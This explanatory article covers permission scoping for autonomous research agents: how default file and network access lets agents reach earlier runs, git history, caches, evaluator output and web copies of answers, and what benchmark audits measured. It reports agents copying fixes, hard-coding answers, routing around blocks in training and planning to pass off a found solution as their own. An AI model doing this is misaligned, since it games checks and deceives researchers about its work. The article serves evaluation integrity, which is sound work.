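# Permission scoping for autonomous research agents: how file access lets them copy earlier results, and how to limit it

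## What a research agent can read by default, and what counts as copying

An autonomous research agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments by issuing commands and editing files over many steps. Researchers use these agents to tune machine-learning models, analyse data and check published findings. For example, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers and had them rebuild the results tables from scratch.

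An agent's computer usually holds more than its task requires, which may include the output of earlier attempts, other agents' work, or the answer used to score its result. Permission scoping means deciding which files the agent can open and making the computer enforce that decision. This matters for research because an agent that can read an existing answer can submit it as its own finding, as agents often did in early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system. Such copying requires only read permission, which common agent software grants more freely than any other permission.

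### How an agent runs a command

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. A program around it, called the harness, passes it tasks, carries out the actions it requests and records them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the structure that determines what a model can access and how it may act. The same model can therefore have very different access in different laboratories.

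*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the current directory and the user's request. The model then replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something. One of the tools is a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. If the model requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file, the harness runs it, adds the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes its final message. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to final output.

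Whatever a command prints becomes part of the prompt for the steps that follow. If an agent prints an old results file while looking around at the start of a run, it can use the figures in that file when it writes its own analysis.

Each run has a workspace, the directory assigned to the agent. In Codex's shell tool, the working directory is a parameter of the call, along with the command and a time limit. The operating system resolves relative paths from this directory, but setting it doesn't confine the agent there. A command can use a full path to reach files elsewhere, and running `ls ..` from the workspace lists the contents of the directory above it.

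### Why the default is nearly the whole disk

Suppose a laboratory runs its agents on one shared Linux server, under a single account named `lab`. An agent is asked to reproduce the main table of a published paper from the dataset and a written description of the methods. This is the twenty-first run on the server.

| Directory | Contents |
|---|---|
| `/srv/data` | The dataset |
| `/srv/runs/21` | The agent's workspace, with the task and the methods description |
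| `/srv/runs/01` to `/srv/runs/20` | Twenty earlier runs, with their scripts, logs and final tables |
| `/srv/paper` | The published paper and its authors' code |
| `/srv/eval` | The evaluator, meaning the code that scores the output, and the reference answer it uses |

The server example is an illustration, but the arrangement is realistic. Kohler and colleagues gave each agent a workspace with the task, the extracted methods, blank tables and a link to the data. The original paper and code were on the same machine, outside the workspace. They prohibited the agents from leaving the workspace, explaining that an agent could otherwise simplify its task by opening the original code or results.

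On the illustrative server, the agent's access comes about as follows:

1. A researcher logs in as `lab`, and the operating system attaches that account to every program in the session.
2. The researcher starts the harness. A new program normally takes on the account of the program that started it, so the harness also runs as `lab`.
3. The model requests `cat /srv/runs/07/results.csv`. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts `cat`, and both run as `lab`.
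4. `cat` asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file. The kernel compares the account with the permissions on the file and its directories. `lab` owns the file, so the kernel opens it.

The kernel checks whether an account may perform an operation, such as reading or writing, on a file. This check doesn't depend on the task. If the researcher wrote "work only from the dataset" in the prompt, that instruction went to the model and never reached the kernel.

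Linux file permissions set what a file's owner, its group and everyone else may do with it, including whether they may read, write or execute it. These permissions work well for separating users. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stores its login credentials on Linux in a file with mode 0600, which lets the owner read and write the file and shuts out other ordinary accounts. It doesn't shut out commands run by the owner's own agent, because they run under the owner's account. Windows produces the same result through a different mechanism. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that each process carries a token with an identity, and that lists attached to files define which identities may read, write or execute them.

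*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal, in its glossary, as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and a domain as the set of objects that a principal can currently access. An agent running as `lab` is not a separate principal, so it works in the domain of the person who launched it, which that person may have built up over years of unrelated projects.

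Agent developers are open about how much access their agents have. By default, Codex runs with a real user's permissions and, in Wiesen's words, "can do everything the user can do" unless something else restrains it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports the same of OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw, agents that people install on their own computers. Every component of these agents runs with the user's full privileges, and no internal boundary contains a fault in one component.

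### Ambient authority and least privilege

Ambient authority is the access a program has because of the account it runs under, whatever its task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. A skill that runs in the user's local environment can access the cloud credentials in the user's configuration files, even though nobody authorized it to use any particular credential.

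Putting the agent in a container, a packaged environment with its own file tree, does not necessarily stop it from reading earlier results. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a containerized coding agent with credentials in its environment, a connection to internal services and write access to a shared filesystem. The agent needs a shell to do its job, but the people who deploy such agents often set no explicit limits on the access that comes with it. In a laboratory, earlier results are most likely to be on shared storage.

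The usual remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard formulation, which covers every program and every user of a system. They argued mainly that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, but they also noted that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. This second benefit matters a good deal for research. If only the evaluator can open `/srv/eval`, nobody has to search an agent's logs for signs that it read the reference answer there.

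Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes the classic case of a program using its authority for something other than its intended purpose. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where billing records were also stored, and it destroyed those records when a user gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. A research agent is in a similar position because it follows instructions from the prompt using the account's permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on the developer's task, so that a request to fix a failing test does not also grant write access to the system that builds and releases the software.

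Phone apps follow this fifty-year-old principle, but agents rarely do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts Android apps, which can access only their own part of the filesystem, with agents, which typically have the same access to all their tools whatever the current task requires. Agents are harder to restrict because their tasks come from users who type requests in ordinary language and may know nothing about security, whereas an app's developer can work out its needs in advance. Wiesen's team faced the same difficulty with Codex. They rejected AppContainer, a Windows mechanism for isolating apps, because it suits programs whose access needs are known in advance, while Codex has to run shells, Python, build tools and whatever else the agent decides it needs.

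This is a fair argument for broad access to software and a much weaker one for broad access to results. A research agent may well need a Python library that nobody listed beforehand, but it is hard to see how it could unexpectedly need the final table of run 7 for a reproduction.

### Preventing damage and preventing copying

Access control for agents has two aims that people easily confuse. One is to prevent damage, such as deleted files, a corrupted dataset or private data sent to a stranger. This mostly requires limits on writing and network access. The other is to prevent copying, which mostly requires limits on reading.

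The default permissions of current coding agents are designed to prevent damage. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in its workspace and use the internet only with the user's permission. OpenAI also offers a "read-only" mode, in which Codex can inspect files but not edit them. This mode limits damage strictly, but on the illustrative server it would still let the agent read all twenty earlier runs.

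Claude Code's sandbox also restricts writing more than reading, but it is off by default. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits the files, processes and network a process can reach. With Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can still read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. An optional setting blocks them from reading the home directory and other places that hold user files. Without the sandbox, the limits are even weaker. In the mode that asks for approval of each edit or command, Claude Code prompts the user before its own file tools go outside the working directory, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

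Developers sometimes choose to give an agent broad read access even when doing so takes extra work. OpenAI's engineers redesigned the Windows version of Codex to run commands under separate accounts created for the purpose. Windows by default stops one user from reading another's profile directory, so the change would have cut the agent off from many of the developer's files. The engineers wanted the agent to read whatever the real user could, and Wiesen describes an extra setup step that grants the new accounts read access to the user's profile and other common directories. That is sensible for someone writing software on a laptop, but a laboratory that wants an independent reproduction would prefer the default restriction.

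The two aims overlap. Network access is also a concern for copying, because an agent can download a published answer. An agent that can write to a shared folder can leave results there for other agents to find. But a system can do well on one aim and badly on the other, and "sandboxed" in a product description usually refers to preventing damage.

### What counts as copying

Copying means presenting a prior result as the output of work the agent was asked to do itself. A prior result is any existing answer to the agent's task, such as an earlier run's output, another agent's work or a published finding. Reading a prior result or using it openly is not copying. If the agent on the illustrative server opens the table from run 7 and says in its final message that it took a figure from there, it has not copied. The researcher then knows that the agent did not reproduce the figure.

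Much depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues distinguish three exercises that all go by the name of reproduction:

- Re-running the original authors' code on the same data. The agent has to open the code in `/srv/paper`, since running it is the whole job.
- Rebuilding the analysis from the information in the paper and the same data. Here the authors' code spoils the exercise, which is meant to show whether the paper describes its methods well enough for somebody else to follow them.
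- Testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices in the analysis. Reading the code is ordinary preparation, because the agent needs to know which choices to vary.

The kernel handles the same request to open the same file in each case, but people will draw different conclusions from the output. In the rebuilding study by Kohler and colleagues, the three agents that most often matched the sign of the original coefficients did so about 85–91% of the time. These percentages measure the agents' ability to rebuild an analysis only if the agents worked without the original tables.

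By contrast, a laboratory doing open-ended research, such as developing a more accurate forecasting model, should want its agent to read the twenty earlier runs, much as a scientist reads the literature before starting an experiment. If run 21 improves the code from run 20, the improvement is real, and blocking access to run 20 would only waste computing time. But if the laboratory wants to know whether a fresh attempt arrives at the same estimate as the others, the agent can't read even one earlier run, because agreement between the two would no longer count as independent evidence. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for measuring ability, requires even stricter limits, because an agent that reads the reference answer mainly demonstrates that it can find files, not that it can do the task.

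The crudest form of copying is hard-coding, in which a script prints numbers it never computed from the data. In a less clear-cut case, the agent writes a real analysis, compares its output with the published figure and keeps changing the code until the two match. Kohler and colleagues withheld the original papers partly to prevent this. Every number the finished script produces comes from the data, so a reviewer who reads only the script may find nothing wrong. It is still copying if the agent presents the match as an independent result, because the agent used the published figure to choose which version of the analysis to keep.

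File permissions can limit which answers an agent reaches during a run, but not what its model learned in training. The training data may have included a well-known paper or its code, in which case the model can repeat a figure without opening any file. To check for this, Kohler and colleagues ran an additional test on ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five from before the models' August 2025 knowledge cutoff and five from after it.

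The definition also leaves out intent. An agent told to "reproduce this table" that finds twenty attempts in the next directory may assume the laboratory left them there to help, and nothing on the server indicates otherwise. Whether run 21 should have access to `/srv/runs` and `/srv/paper` depends on what the laboratory wants to conclude from the result, and someone has to decide that before the run starts.

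## Finding the paths from the agent's shell to an existing answer

A laboratory needs to know which prior results an agent can reach before deciding which ones it may read. The agent can often reach more than the person who set up the machine expects, because answers remain in places that few people think of as storage, such as a repository's deleted branches or the message an evaluator prints when a submission fails.

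### How to make the list

The procedure covers one task and one account. Most of its commands are ones that researchers have recorded agents running.

1. Write down what an answer to this task would look like on disk. Include likely file names and a few distinctive strings, such as a coefficient from the published table.
2. Open a shell through the harness, under the agent's account and in a fresh workspace. An administrator's own login may show a different set of files.
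3. List the workspace, the directories above it and the attached drives, using `ls -la`, `ls ..` and `mount`.
4. Search everything the account can read, by name with `find` and by content with `grep -r`. A content search misses most compressed and binary files, so open archives, databases and saved Python objects separately.
5. Find every symbolic link in the workspace (a file that only points to another path) and note where it leads.
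6. In each version-control repository, list all branches and tags, and any saved versions that no branch leads to.
7. Look through temporary directories, package caches and the home directory, including the harness's own logs and memory files.
8. Submit a deliberately wrong answer and read everything the evaluator prints.
9. If the agent has network access, search the web for the task.

For each answer, the record should include the path, what it holds and the command that exposed it. The command shows whether an agent would have to look for the answer or could come across it during ordinary work.

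### Neighbouring directories and earlier runs

Answers from earlier runs are often the easiest to reach, because many harnesses create workspaces side by side. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, describes a task that required synthetic data Claude Code could not generate. The agent searched the project's directories for a folder with the dataset's name and found five, all left by earlier runs. It then copied about 6 MB of saved files into its workspace, including importance scores and model outputs that other agents had computed from scratch. The researchers caught this while setting up the benchmark and isolated the workspaces before the final runs.

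The agent was looking for a missing dataset, which is ordinary work, and did not search for results. But a folder named after a dataset also held computed output, so an inventory based only on names like `results` or `answers` would have missed that folder.

Machines in a computing cluster usually share storage, so a similar search there could cover any user's runs that the agent's account has permission to read. The nearest documented example is the *ResearchGym* case, in which all the runs were in one project folder.

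Some laboratories rely on instructions to keep agents out of these directories. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a set-up in which the instructions forbade the research agent from reading earlier runs, but access control did not block it. Such directories belong on the list because it covers what the agent can read. The researchers did separate the agent's configuration directory from their own, which hid their saved memories and earlier conversations with the model. Those memories and conversations are easy to overlook, and a conversation about last month's run may well contain its result.

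Logs on somebody else's server can also contain answers. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a web-search agent that opened another project's published evaluation logs, which showed an earlier solver's answer to the same question and whether it was correct.

### Source code that defines the task

The code that defines a task can reveal what the agent is supposed to find out. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding assistants were put on a simulated island, where each controlled a body through text commands. The agents had no assigned task or score. A file in the workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored, and whenever it stopped, the harness sent a message asking it to continue. The researchers wanted to see what the agents would do over thirty hours and whether they would learn anything useful.

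In early runs the agents had no sandbox. Some read the source code that defined the island, while others found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Agents also inferred from the surrounding directories that they were the subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

Access to the source code would have undermined the study's findings about learning. The code contains rules that the researchers didn't explain to the agents. For example, a hard enough impact from a rock creates new cubes, and a thrown object keeps part of the thrower's velocity. In the later, sandboxed runs, agents worked out such rules by experiment. One threw blocks with the same settings from the ground and from mid-air, then compared the heights they reached. An agent that had read the source code could have written the same rule in its notes without throwing anything, and a researcher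 reading only the notes could not have told the difference.

The prompt for the main experiment told each agent to work only inside its workspace. The team enforced this with Bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing tool, which gave each agent its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. The case is useful because the agents had no score to improve. The prompt encouraged them to explore, and without a sandbox they could also explore the computer outside the island.

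### Version-control history

Git, a version-control system, stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. Moving or deleting a name leaves the commit in git's storage until a clean-up removes it. So if someone restores a project to last year's version, the files in the directory change, but this year's commits may still be in storage.

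The SWE-bench benchmark restores old versions in this way to test agents on software bugs that developers of public projects have already fixed. The agent gets the project as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests score its repair. In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on the benchmark's issue tracker that agents could read the later commits, including the one with the fix. Running `git log --all` prints the history of every branch, so an agent could find a commit message that matched the bug, print the change and apply it.

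The maintainers already had code to remove future history and had believed it was enough. They fixed the code and issued new containers without the later commits. They said the loophole had affected only a small fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they had searched only quickly and had no automatic way to check old runs.

The same flaw persisted in related benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code used to build SWE-bench Multilingual's containers cleaned the history only for Python projects. For projects in other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact, so an agent could use an identifier from the task description to find the fix. The public containers for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, can also retain future commits, according to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Cursor, which makes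 a coding tool, has since rerun both benchmarks with the history removed and the network restricted to see how the scores change.

Removing later commits may not be enough, because earlier commits can also contain the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a security flaw in a Go package and found the original fix with a single `git log` query. The paper points out that when an old bug returns, an earlier commit to a different file may already contain the solution.

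### What happens when one route closes

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened when the Qwen team at Alibaba kept training its model after closing the git route. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Here the reward depended on completing software tasks. The team knew about the SWE-bench loophole and had removed remote links, branches and tags from the repositories.

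Later in training, agents began to reconnect the local repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to download the history with `git clone` or `curl`. The team kept network access on because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. The team then inspected runs by hand and found that the exploits had effectively disappeared.

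That rule matches text, so it catches only commands that resemble those the team had already seen. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a command that it would have missed. They work at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, where one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The Poolside team found that the agent was reading fixes from the git history, so it removed the later commits.

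Agents then tried to download the projects from GitHub. Poolside tried blocking the site, which was awkward because the benchmark's own set-up and scoring code needed it. With GitHub blocked, agents turned to web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries. In one run, the agent tried to get an older release of the astronomy library `astropy` with `pip download`, which fetches Python packages without needing a repository link in the command. The attempt failed, but it might have succeeded on a machine with a working package installer.

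Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone cannot solve the problem while agents have network access. A published answer usually exists in several copies, and each copy needs its own entry in the inventory, even if agents have so far used only the most convenient one.

### Caches, temporary directories and links

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do when the obvious copies of the answer are gone. Nine models attempted 20 bug fixes and other changes in three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with three runs per task. Their containers had no network access and no later commits. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer on at least some tasks. After searching the named branches, agents looked in git's internal storage for commits that no branch led to, and then searched the rest of the disk.

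The commands that Gui recorded make a useful checklist for the less obvious places:

- `/tmp`, where agents looked for leftover tests and the copy of the repository from which someone had made theirs
- `/usr/src`, `/usr/lib` and `/usr/include`, where installed source code and libraries are kept
- package caches such as `/var/cache/apt/archives`, which may hold a newer release of the software
- `/run` and `/dev/shm`, which hold temporary system files and shared memory

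These places held nothing useful in Gui's containers, but they can on other machines. *DeNovoSWE* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents rebuild whole software projects from documentation, removes local caches and pre-installed copies of the package before each run, because either could contain the original code. Reused containers are a related risk. The set-up in *Scientific Agents* (2026) cleared only the workspace between runs, so `/tmp` and the administrator's home directory persisted.

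Symbolic links are worth checking separately because laboratories often create them on purpose, for example to avoid copying a large dataset into every workspace. A link gives the agent no new permissions, but it reveals a path outside the workspace. If `data` is a link to `/srv/data`, the command `ls data/..` lists `/srv` rather than the workspace.

The nearest documented case involves a git worktree, an extra working directory attached to an existing repository. Each worktree has its own files, but all of them share one store of commits. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) describes agents working to improve a program that identifies Quranic verses in speech transcripts. One Codex agent, running in a worktree, used the shared store to read logs from an earlier study and a Claude agent's unfinished solution on another branch. Codex's write restrictions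 did not prevent this. The researchers discarded the run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the repository with a single commit and no shared history.

### How ordinary work leads to answers

One of the runs that Gui reproduces shows how a reasonable question can turn into a search for the answer. A DeepSeek model had to fix a timing bug in a Linux network driver. It first looked for another version of the kernel's source code to confirm the order of some operations, searching the disk for a file with the driver's name, as a programmer might. The model then noticed that its repository was a copy of one in a temporary directory, and considered whether the original might contain future commits. It checked the original's branches, listed the temporary directory, looked for unreachable commits, tried the kernel's website and searched the package caches. When these attempts failed, it went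 back to the task.

Git had recorded the temporary directory's path when someone copied the repository, so the agent had a new place to look. Error messages can also reveal paths. When a Python program crashes, it normally prints the full path of each file involved, so a failure in a shared module can reveal where a laboratory keeps its code.

Sometimes a message contains the answer itself. In the first study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the scoring program's report listed the expected verses whenever the agent's program got one wrong. Reading the report was part of the job, so the agents didn't have to search for the answers.

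A broad content search is probably the most common risk in research work. An agent that wants to know how a variable is coded may run `grep -r` on a directory that contains the dataset, the original authors' code and the logs of earlier runs. The command prints every matching line into the prompt. Listing a directory is less serious because it shows only names, but the agent still learns what it could open next.

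An inventory of paths to an existing answer should also include accidental ones. Gui counts `git log --all` as honest work, even if it happens to show later commits, because programmers use it routinely. But an answer found that way is just as much of a problem for a laboratory that needs an independent result.

### Why agents use what they find

One reason an agent may use an answer it finds is that the researcher has expressed the goal as a score. Askarbekuly and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to keep any change that improved the score and discard the rest. Both agents wrote similar general algorithms at first. Claude stopped when progress slowed and refused to add special cases for individual recordings. Codex kept going, and its three final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse identifiers. One program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its verse.

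The instructions did not prohibit this. In a second study, the researchers withheld the expected verses from the error reports, set aside recordings for a final test, told the agents about that test and isolated the runs. The hard-coding disappeared, but the researchers made all four changes together, so they could not tell which was responsible.

Training may also be a cause. Gui argues that searching for the fix is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked answers. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so differences in their behaviour presumably came from training. The models tended to search more on harder tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They did not search on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

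Gui did not observe the models' training, so this explanation is an inference. The Qwen team has more direct evidence, because it watched new routes appear during training. The behaviour isn't inevitable. In Gui's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 searched outside the repository on only one task, a build failure, where checking the installed packages was a normal part of the work.

Unclear instructions seem to explain a large part of the problem. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models with a standard prompt and then with an added instruction to work only from the repository provided. The instruction prohibited looking at the project's online source, future commits or local caches, and reproducing memorized solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual with network access, it reduced the share of runs with an attempted shortcut from 61–90% to 10–14%. A panel of language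 models, which mostly agreed with human reviewers, judged the attempts. With the standard prompt, disconnecting the network hardly changed the attempt rate.

Many agents that take a shortcut will therefore stop if someone tells them it is one. Stating the rules plainly takes almost no effort and belongs in every task. At those rates, however, a laboratory with twenty runs could still expect two or three attempts, and Poolside's added instruction likewise reduced the behaviour without ending it. Ludwig and colleagues regard prompts as a complement to operating-system isolation.

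Labelling an answer may not discourage an agent from using it if the agent has no instruction about it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places reference solutions in a directory called `admin`, with a note explaining what they are. In a run without any instruction about the directory, the model Kimi K3 found a solution and wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning. It planned to run the solution to get the correct output, then derive its own version from that output, which might have looked like original work.

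### The list for the illustrative server

Suppose that the workspaces on the illustrative server are worktrees of one git repository, that each has a link called `data` to `/srv/data`, and that the server has an internet connection. For run 21, the procedure might produce these entries:

1. **`/srv/runs/01` to `/srv/runs/20`:** twenty final tables, with the scripts and logs behind them. `ls ..` shows the directories.
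2. **`/srv/paper`:** the published table and the authors' code. A search of `/srv` for a variable name would print lines from the code.
3. **`/srv/eval`:** the reference answer and the scoring code, which the same search would reach.
4. **The shared git repository:** any tables that earlier runs committed, even if someone has since deleted their directories. `git log --all` lists the commits.
5. **`/srv/data`:** possibly cleaned data or estimates that an earlier run saved next to the original files. The agent has to open this directory to do its task.
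6. **The `data` link:** `ls data/..` lists `/srv` and so reveals the directories for the paper, the evaluator and the other runs.
7. **`/tmp`:** intermediate tables that earlier scripts left behind.
8. **The home directory of `lab`:** command history, caches, and any conversation logs or memory files that the harness keeps there.
9. **The evaluator's messages:** the correct values, if the program prints them when a submission is wrong.
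10. **The list of running programs:** `ps aux` can show the commands of other runs in progress, including the paths of their output files.
11. **The internet:** the paper on the journal's website, and perhaps the authors' code in a public repository.

If the laboratory moved only `/srv/eval` to another machine, the agent could still read the published table in `/srv/paper`. It could also find the same figures in the output of any earlier run that had reproduced them.

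## Estimating how often agents copy and how far it changes results

A laboratory that has listed the answers an agent can reach still needs to estimate how likely the agent is to use them. Published rates of copying range from zero to more than half of all runs, partly because models and tasks differ and partly because researchers count different things.

The retrieval rate is the share of runs in which the agent obtains an existing answer. Score inflation is the number of points that access to existing answers adds to the agent's score. It helps to separate the two because an agent that looked up every answer would have a retrieval rate of 100% but no score inflation if it could have solved every task unaided.

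### Cursor's measurements on coding benchmarks

Cursor used SWE-bench Pro to measure how often agents copy and how far copying changes results. According to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the company had a language model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort. (Reward hacking means scoring well by a route the task's designers did not intend, and copying is one form of it.) The auditor read the problem statement and full transcript of each run, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked it out.

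In 57% of the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history on its own machine. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Most of the retrieval therefore went over the web, so a laboratory that deleted the later commits but left the network open would have closed only the smaller route. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* also names online solutions as the most common loophole in that benchmark of command-line tasks. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluation company Scale AI found that blocking a single website, Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%.

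Cursor then reran the tasks in a stricter harness. Before each run, this harness deletes the `.git` directory and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for scoring. It also refuses network access by default, although a proxy, a program that relays network requests, lets the agent install packages from a list of approved registries. The scores changed as follows:

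| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% to 73.0% | 91.2% to 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% to 54.0% | 79.2% to 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fell by less than 1 point | Fell by less than 1 point |

The leak changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cursor published Multilingual results for 18 combinations of model and effort level. Composer 2.5 came ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

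Cursor sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code, as an alternative to public ones. But the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, was for Cursor's own model, Composer.

Independent work also found higher scores when agents could reach the answers. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks before and after removing later commits from the git history. None of the eight improved. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model made only one attempt per task, so a drop of 2 points, or six tasks, could be chance. In Cursor's runs on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points, depending on its effort level, even though Cursor also restricted the network. The size of the effect evidently depends on the harness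 as well as the model.

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed networks on 23 tasks in which agents rebuild parts of video games, most of them from public projects. With the network open, four of the five agents retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than with it closed. Because there are so few tasks, each is worth more than 4 points, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

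### How much of the score depended on retrieval

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs, but it lost only 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor closed the routes. The following calculation, which is not Cursor's own, reconciles the two figures. For every 100 tasks:

1. With open access, the agent solved 87.1 tasks.
2. It retrieved the fix for 63% of these, or 54.9 tasks, and solved the other 32.2 without retrieval.
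3. In the strict harness, it solved 73.0 tasks.
4. If these include the same 32.2, the other 40.8 must be tasks for which it had previously retrieved the fix.
5. It could therefore solve 40.8 of the 54.9 tasks without retrieval, or about 74%.

Score inflation is thus the product of the score with open access, the share of successes that used retrieval, and the share of those that the agent could not have achieved without it. Here that is 87.1 × 0.63 × 0.257, or about 14.1 points. A less capable agent that used retrieval equally often would show more inflation because more of its successes would depend on the retrieved answers.

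The calculation assumes that the audited runs produced the published score and that the auditor classified them correctly. It also assumes that an agent that solves a task once will always solve it, and that one that fails will always fail, but agents are less consistent than that. One agent that Che and colleagues tested three times on each of 72 tasks solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once but only 27.8% all three times.

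A more cautious calculation does not assume consistency. Even if Opus 4.8 solved in the strict harness all 32.2 tasks that it had solved without retrieval and all 12.9 that it had failed, those would account for only 45.1 of its 73.0 successes there. At least 27.9 must therefore come from the tasks with retrieved fixes, which means the agent could solve at least half of those tasks on its own.

Both results also depend on how well the strict harness worked. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control, and a package registry can hold a newer release that contains the fix. If the agent retrieved the fix that way, it would look more capable than it was. The restrictions may also have blocked documentation that an honest programmer would have used, which would make the agent look less capable.

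The purpose of the run determines which figure matters. The 14 points matter to someone choosing a coding model from a leaderboard, while the 63% matters to a laboratory that wants an independent reproduction, even though the agent could have solved many of those tasks unaided.

The distinction also affects what to do with a run in which the agent copied. Evaluators commonly count it as a failure, which is safe but can greatly understate ability. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with the 73% it achieved when Cursor removed the opportunity to copy.

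METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The attempts included exposing hidden tests and extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Neither figure shows how the model would have performed if it had been unable to cheat. Establishing that would require a rerun in a closed environment.

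### Studies that found little copying

*Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026) reports much lower rates from a system with weak boundaries. In the experiment, one agent writes a program from a specification, and others read the code and answer 15 multiple-choice questions about its design. The agents worked in directories inside the project that held the specifications and answer keys, with no operating-system sandbox.

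Lin checked the transcripts of 1,728 question-answering runs, 1,476 of which are in the main analysis. In 62 of those 1,476 runs (4.2%), the agent read files, listed directories or ran git commands outside its workspace. One agent's search of the parent directory returned other agents' answers. No agent in the main analysis opened the specification or the answer key. Leaving out all 62 runs changed accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points.

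The agents had little reason to look elsewhere, because the code they needed was in the workspace. Their accuracy was already 96.7%, so even perfect copying could have added only about 3 points. These results show that broad access can do little harm on an easy task with complete materials, but the findings can't be extended to harder tasks.

A comparison in the same study supports this reading. In another 72 runs, Lin gave the agents the questions without the code to see how much they could answer from general knowledge. In 11 of these runs (15%), the agent read files outside its workspace, and in three it opened files that contained answers.

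Lin's totals imply that those three agents answered fewer than half of their questions correctly, compared with about 97% in the other 69 runs. Copying seems to have lowered their scores, probably because the harness shuffles the options for each run, so a letter copied from another file would often point to the wrong option.

Copying was also rare on benchmarks with open internet access. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched old transcripts from SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Of five models that attempted 498 tasks, only OpenAI's o3 solved any by looking up newer code, and it did so on two. Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits in the git history, but never the one with the fix. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, reports a manual check that found no agent looking up solutions, although all of them could use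 the web. Web access made up less than 1% of their tool calls.

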